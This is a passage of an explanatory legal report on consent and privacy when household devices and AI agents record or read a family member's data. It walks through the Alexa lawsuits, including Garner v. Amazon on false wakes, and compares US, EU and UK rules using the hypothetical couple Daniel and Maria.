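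These cases all limit what the state may do, so they don't give Daniel a claim against Maria. In a law-journal article, Swaminatha cites a 2003 ruling that found no Fourth Amendment violation when a hacker searched a computer, even though the FBI knew about the search and tacitly went along with it. If Maria, on her own initiative, used an agent to search Daniel's papers and took the results to the police, the Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't protect him. He would have to rely on other laws, such as those against unauthorised access to computers.

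### Does one Alexa account cover the household?

Someone who registers a device with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, accepts terms on behalf of "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". Several lawsuits have tested whether this binds people who never saw the terms.

In 2019 parents sued on behalf of children, alleging that Alexa had recorded them without consent. Amazon replied that the parents had agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration rather than in court, and that the children had to do the same. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument under Washington state law in *B.F. v. Amazon.com Inc*. The children's claims relied on recording laws that Amazon would have to obey even without the parents' contracts, not on the terms of those contracts.

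A magistrate judge had warned earlier in the case that Amazon's argument could bind even a casual visitor. The law professor Eric Goldman thought this missed the point. In *Amazon Can't Force Arbitration of Minors' Privacy Claims Based on Alexa Recordings*, on his blog, he objects that parents could use their children to bring claims they had given up themselves. He suggests that companies could avoid this by stating that parents accept the terms for their dependants. The wider question was not tested in that case. MediaPost's *Amazon And Families End Privacy Battle Over 'Voiceprint' Collection* reported that the families withdrew the case by agreement, without disclosing whether Amazon had paid them. Mealey's (2022) reported that the judge dismissed it on 21 December without prejudice, which leaves the families free to sue again.

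Two months before its ruling on the children, the Ninth Circuit sent an adult to arbitration in *Hayley Tice v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021). Tice had complained that Alexa recorded her at home. The trial judge held that California law bound her to most of the terms because her husband had accepted them, but let her take one claim to court, about recordings that nobody had prompted. The appeals court reversed that exception and left the arbitrator to decide whether the terms covered the claim. Judge Eaton dissented, arguing that it was unfair to bind her to "limitless terms" because of her marriage. The rulings on Tice and the children concern where people may bring a claim, not whether they consented to the recordings.

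*Garner v. Amazon* began in 2021. Judge Robert Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the wiretap claims of people who had registered their own devices, because they had consented to the recordings, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit’s Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022) reported. The claims of four people without registered devices remained when he addressed consent in the court's *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 31 March.

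Amazon argued that two of the plaintiffs had let their spouses register on their behalf. Lasnik agreed about Michael McNealy, who had bought the device with his wife, let her use his name for anything electronic and asked her to set up particular functions. He disagreed about Lorlie Tesoriero, whose husband had bought and set up the device. She had said that she left technical matters to him, but a jury could find that this did not authorise him to accept terms for her. Daniel's position would be closer to McNealy's if he had asked Maria to add his music to the speaker they bought together, and closer to Tesoriero's if he had merely let her look after the gadgets.

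Lasnik also rejected Amazon's argument that the terms bound everyone who used the device. A person does not accept a contract by using an appliance that somebody else bought. Unlike people who share a shopping account, Alexa users do not have to sign in or claim to be the account holder.

He distinguished between speaking to Alexa and being overheard. Anyone who gives Alexa a command consents to having it recorded, because the device can't work otherwise. A "false wake" occurs when Alexa mistakes some other sound for its wake word and records a conversation meant for people in the room. About one recording in a hundred was a false wake. Tesoriero had not consented to these before she sued, because nothing proved she knew about them. Once she had sued, she did know, and she impliedly consented by continuing to live with the device and use it.

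This last step matters for the proposals to notify Daniel when Maria turns on agents. A notice would let him protect himself, but under Lasnik's reasoning it might also weaken a later claim, because he would have kept using the PC with full knowledge. Lawmakers who want people to receive notices would need to state in the law that staying in one's own home is not consent.

US federal law is more permissive than Washington's. It generally requires only one party's consent to a recording, and Amazon is itself a party when someone speaks to Alexa. Lasnik left it to a trial to decide whether false wakes are intentional interceptions. Tesoriero and two other people without accounts, from Florida and Maryland, can continue their wiretap claims, but only individually. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), the judge refused to let people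 without registered devices sue as a group because they had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person.

Registered users could sue as a group under Washington's consumer law, but Lasnik dismissed their claim because the named plaintiffs had not shown that they read the statements they called misleading. The users asked the court to restore the claim in April 2026, and Amazon opposed the request on 15 May. These are the latest entries in Law360's timeline of the case, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

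In an earlier order on the disclosure of evidence in the same dispute, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that Amazon had refused to hand over recordings of plaintiffs when someone outside the lawsuit held the account. Daniel could face the same obstacle if he wanted to know what a speaker registered to Maria had recorded of him.

Other laws give the decision to a specific person, regardless of who holds the account. Illinois requires companies to get a written release from the person whose voiceprint they collect. In November 2025 a federal judge there let 1.2 million Alexa users sue Amazon as a group under this law, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025). *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), last updated on 7 October 2026, reports that the case had not settled and that mediation was due on 29 October. For children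 under 13, US law gives the choice to parents. Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay a $25 million penalty over children's recordings and to tell parents how they can control what it keeps, according to the US Department of Justice.

### The answers compared

| Area of law | Who decides | What the others can refuse | Whom or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU rules on reading or storing data on a device | The subscriber or the user | Unclear when the two disagree | People whom the files describe |
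| GDPR | The person the data concerns, if the company relies on consent | Processing based on legitimate interests, unless the company has compelling reasons | What relatives do privately at home |
| US police searches | Anyone with common authority over the place | Entry to the home, if present and objecting; passwords may protect files | Searches by family members |
| Washington recording law, as Lasnik applied it | The people whose conversation the device records | Recordings they did not know about | Commands to the device, and recordings they knew might happen |
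| US children's privacy law | A parent, for children under 13 | Nothing, if they are the child | Teenagers and adults |

Nearly all of these rules take effect when somebody reads, stores or records something. When Maria turns on the Windows setting on Monday, no agent has run yet, so Daniel would have little to complain about under any of them. A rule about turning on the setting would have to work like the German one on monitoring software, but that rule relies on a works council, which families don't have. The rules on leaving a shared phone plan apply only after the relationship has broken down.

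The largest gap concerns Daniel's letter in Maria's Documents folder. Maria is the user and requested the service. The household exemption covers her, and the police aren't involved. Laws about recording conversations don't normally apply to a letter she already has. Daniel's best claim would be under the GDPR against the agent's provider, but only if the provider used the letter for its own purposes. If the family lived in the United States, he might have no claim.

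Neither these rulings nor the ICO's page deals with a setting that turns on agents for every account on a device. Such a case may have gone unnoticed, but Microsoft's switch is only about a year old, so a dispute has had little time to reach a judgment. The closest lawsuit accuses Google of using its Gemini assistant to track people's private email, chats and video calls. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, a federal judge in California dismissed it in July 2026 because the users had not specified what data Google had accessed or what harm they might face, but allowed them to amend their complaint. That case concerns what a company did to its own users, whereas Daniel's complaint would be that Maria made the choice for him. He too would have to show what an agent had read.
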